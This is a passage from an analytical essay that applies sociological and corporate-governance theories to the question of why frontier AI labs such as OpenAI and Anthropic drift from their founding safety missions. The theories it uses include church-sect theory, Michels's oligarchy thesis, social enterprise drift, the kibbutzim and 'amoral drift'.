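Only two of the three labs have drifted, since Safe Superintelligence has so far kept its promise to sell nothing before superintelligence. This lowers the bound to about 14 percent. The labs are also far from independent. People from OpenAI founded the other two, and all three compete for the same researchers and investors. If they were similar enough to count as a single case, the bound would be only 5 percent even if all three had drifted. There is also survivorship bias, because they are among the few labs of this kind that grew large enough to study.

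Historians often learn from a single case by looking closely at the order of events, and each lab has made dozens of decisions whose dates are known. Studying a lab this way can show whether a particular cause was at work there, but not how often such labs drift, which someone deciding whether to trust the next one needs to know.

### Weaknesses in the theory itself

Many sociologists have doubted that church-sect theory works even for religion. Swatos lists their complaints in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society: the theory is vague, its definitions are too loose to test, it describes groups without explaining them, it applies only to certain places and periods, and it has little connection with the rest of sociology. Swatos replies that it has still allowed researchers to organize a tremendous amount of data.

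Benton Johnson defined church and sect by a single variable, how far a group accepts its surroundings. This made the definitions less vague but the theory not much better at explaining change. Saying that a lab has become more churchlike describes what happened but doesn't explain why. The cause has to be hiring, wealth, competition or something else, and most of these also operate in nonreligious organizations.

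The theory also relies heavily on Christian and American cases. Wilson objected to Niebuhr's reliance on American evidence and pointed out that sects don't always begin as schisms. None of the five lasting sects he described began by breaking away from a church. Studies of groups such as Taiwan's Yiguan Dao have widened the evidence only slightly.

Swatos's revision deals with part of this problem by adding a second variable, whether a society has one dominant religion or many competing ones. He added it because the same group may respond differently in each. The theory's American origin may suit these labs, since all three work in a competitive American market. The theory would be a worse guide to a lab in a country where the state chose which companies could build frontier models.

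### Oligarchy in political parties

If causes such as hiring and competition explain the drift, other theories may describe them better. The oldest comes from the sociologist Robert Michels, who studied Europe's socialist parties in *Political Parties* (1911). These parties campaigned for democracy, but small groups of officials ran them. Michels thought this was nearly unavoidable. A large party needs full-time officials, who learn to manage its money, newspapers and procedures, and ordinary members come to depend on them. The officials' careers then depend on the party, so they avoid anything that might lead the government to crush it. Survival gradually replaces revolution as the party's goal, which later sociologists called goal displacement.

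Michels's theory predicts that leaders will soften before ordinary members do, while Niebuhr's predicts that the founders will stay strict and later arrivals will soften. The evidence from the labs is divided. The employees' letter calling for tools to slow AI development and Jacob Coxon's resignation fit Michels's prediction, but Dario Amodei's reported doubts about newer recruits and his decision to announce a delay fit Niebuhr's.

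Michels's "iron law" also has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two internal parties regularly competed for office. None of the three labs has anything like an organized opposition.

### Social enterprises and kibbutzim

Social enterprises are businesses that sell something to serve a social purpose. Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair argued in 2014 that a social enterprise's risk of mission drift depends partly on whether its customers are also the people it exists to help. If they aren't, managers can end up serving paying customers at the expense of those people. A frontier lab has an extreme form of this problem, because its customers are companies and individuals but its stated beneficiary is humanity.

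This theory predicts that a lab will drift toward what its paying customers want. The kinds of safety they value, such as reliable answers, should improve even while protections for outsiders weaken. A lab with no customers should not drift in this way, however many people it hires, whereas under the sect model enough new people can change any lab. Safe Superintelligence could eventually help settle the question. If it grew quickly and relaxed its demands before it sold anything, that would support the sect model.

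Israel's kibbutzim suggest another possibility, that a group may depart from its founding principles because its members gain financially. Their founders believed that members should do the community's work themselves, but many kibbutzim later hired outsiders, especially in their factories. In a hypothetical cooperative with 100 members and $5 million to share, each member gets $50,000. Ten more workers would bring in another $400,000. If they join as members, everyone's share falls to about $49,100. If the cooperative instead pays them wages of $30,000 each, the original members' share rises to $51,000.

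A group that follows this path keeps its principles for a privileged core and leaves a growing share of the work to people with little say in its decisions. The sect model instead predicts that newcomers will become full members and use their influence to relax the rules. Anthropic is between the two, since employees other than the founders will have votes only on limited matters.

The kibbutzim are also evidence against the idea that wealth weakens a group's commitments. The economist Ran Abramitzky found in a 2008 paper that richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep sharing income equally after a financial crisis in the 1980s. Their most productive members had more to lose by leaving. If labs work the same way, financial trouble will threaten their commitments more than success will.

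### Amoral drift

The closest rival explanation comes from corporate law. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments. Suppose a buyer wants to take over a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder would gain $10 by selling, but would give up $50 to prevent the pollution. If that shareholder alone decided, the company would stay clean. But if the shareholder has only a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth just five cents in prevented pollution, so the shareholder takes the $10. Directors who foresee this may have the company pollute before any takeover, so that the buyer has nothing to gain.

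Hart and Zingales suggested protecting directors from shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the labs protected themselves against the wrong people. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a lab's future profits. A lab can't easily replace its researchers or its source of computing power, so these groups can push it toward profit even if ordinary shareholders have no power. Its main example is Altman's return to OpenAI, which the staff and Microsoft supported.

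This theory predicts that drift depends on who has a stake in the profits. A lab still staffed by its original believers would drift if they all held valuable shares, while a lab that paid only salaries and owed nothing to its suppliers could last for generations without drifting. The sect model predicts more drift in the second lab, as newcomers replace the founding generation. OpenAI's history fits the ownership theory fairly well, since its largest changes came after it began giving equity to employees and investors in 2019. But OpenAI gave out equity because it needed capital, and that need may also have caused the drift.

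The chapter may be too pessimistic about governance. It cites research on companies controlled by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States. These companies tend to be fairly profitable, and the arrangement can help preserve a founder's purpose. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from management but still think of themselves as owners. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which may keep them independent of management but give them little time to start thinking like owners.

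In an abstract reprinted by LexBlog, Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that OpenAI and Anthropic let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice for the mission. They know of only one earlier case, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and say that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended. On this view, powerful guardians could keep a lab strict and still defeat its purpose. The sect model can't represent that outcome because it tracks only whether a group's demands survive.
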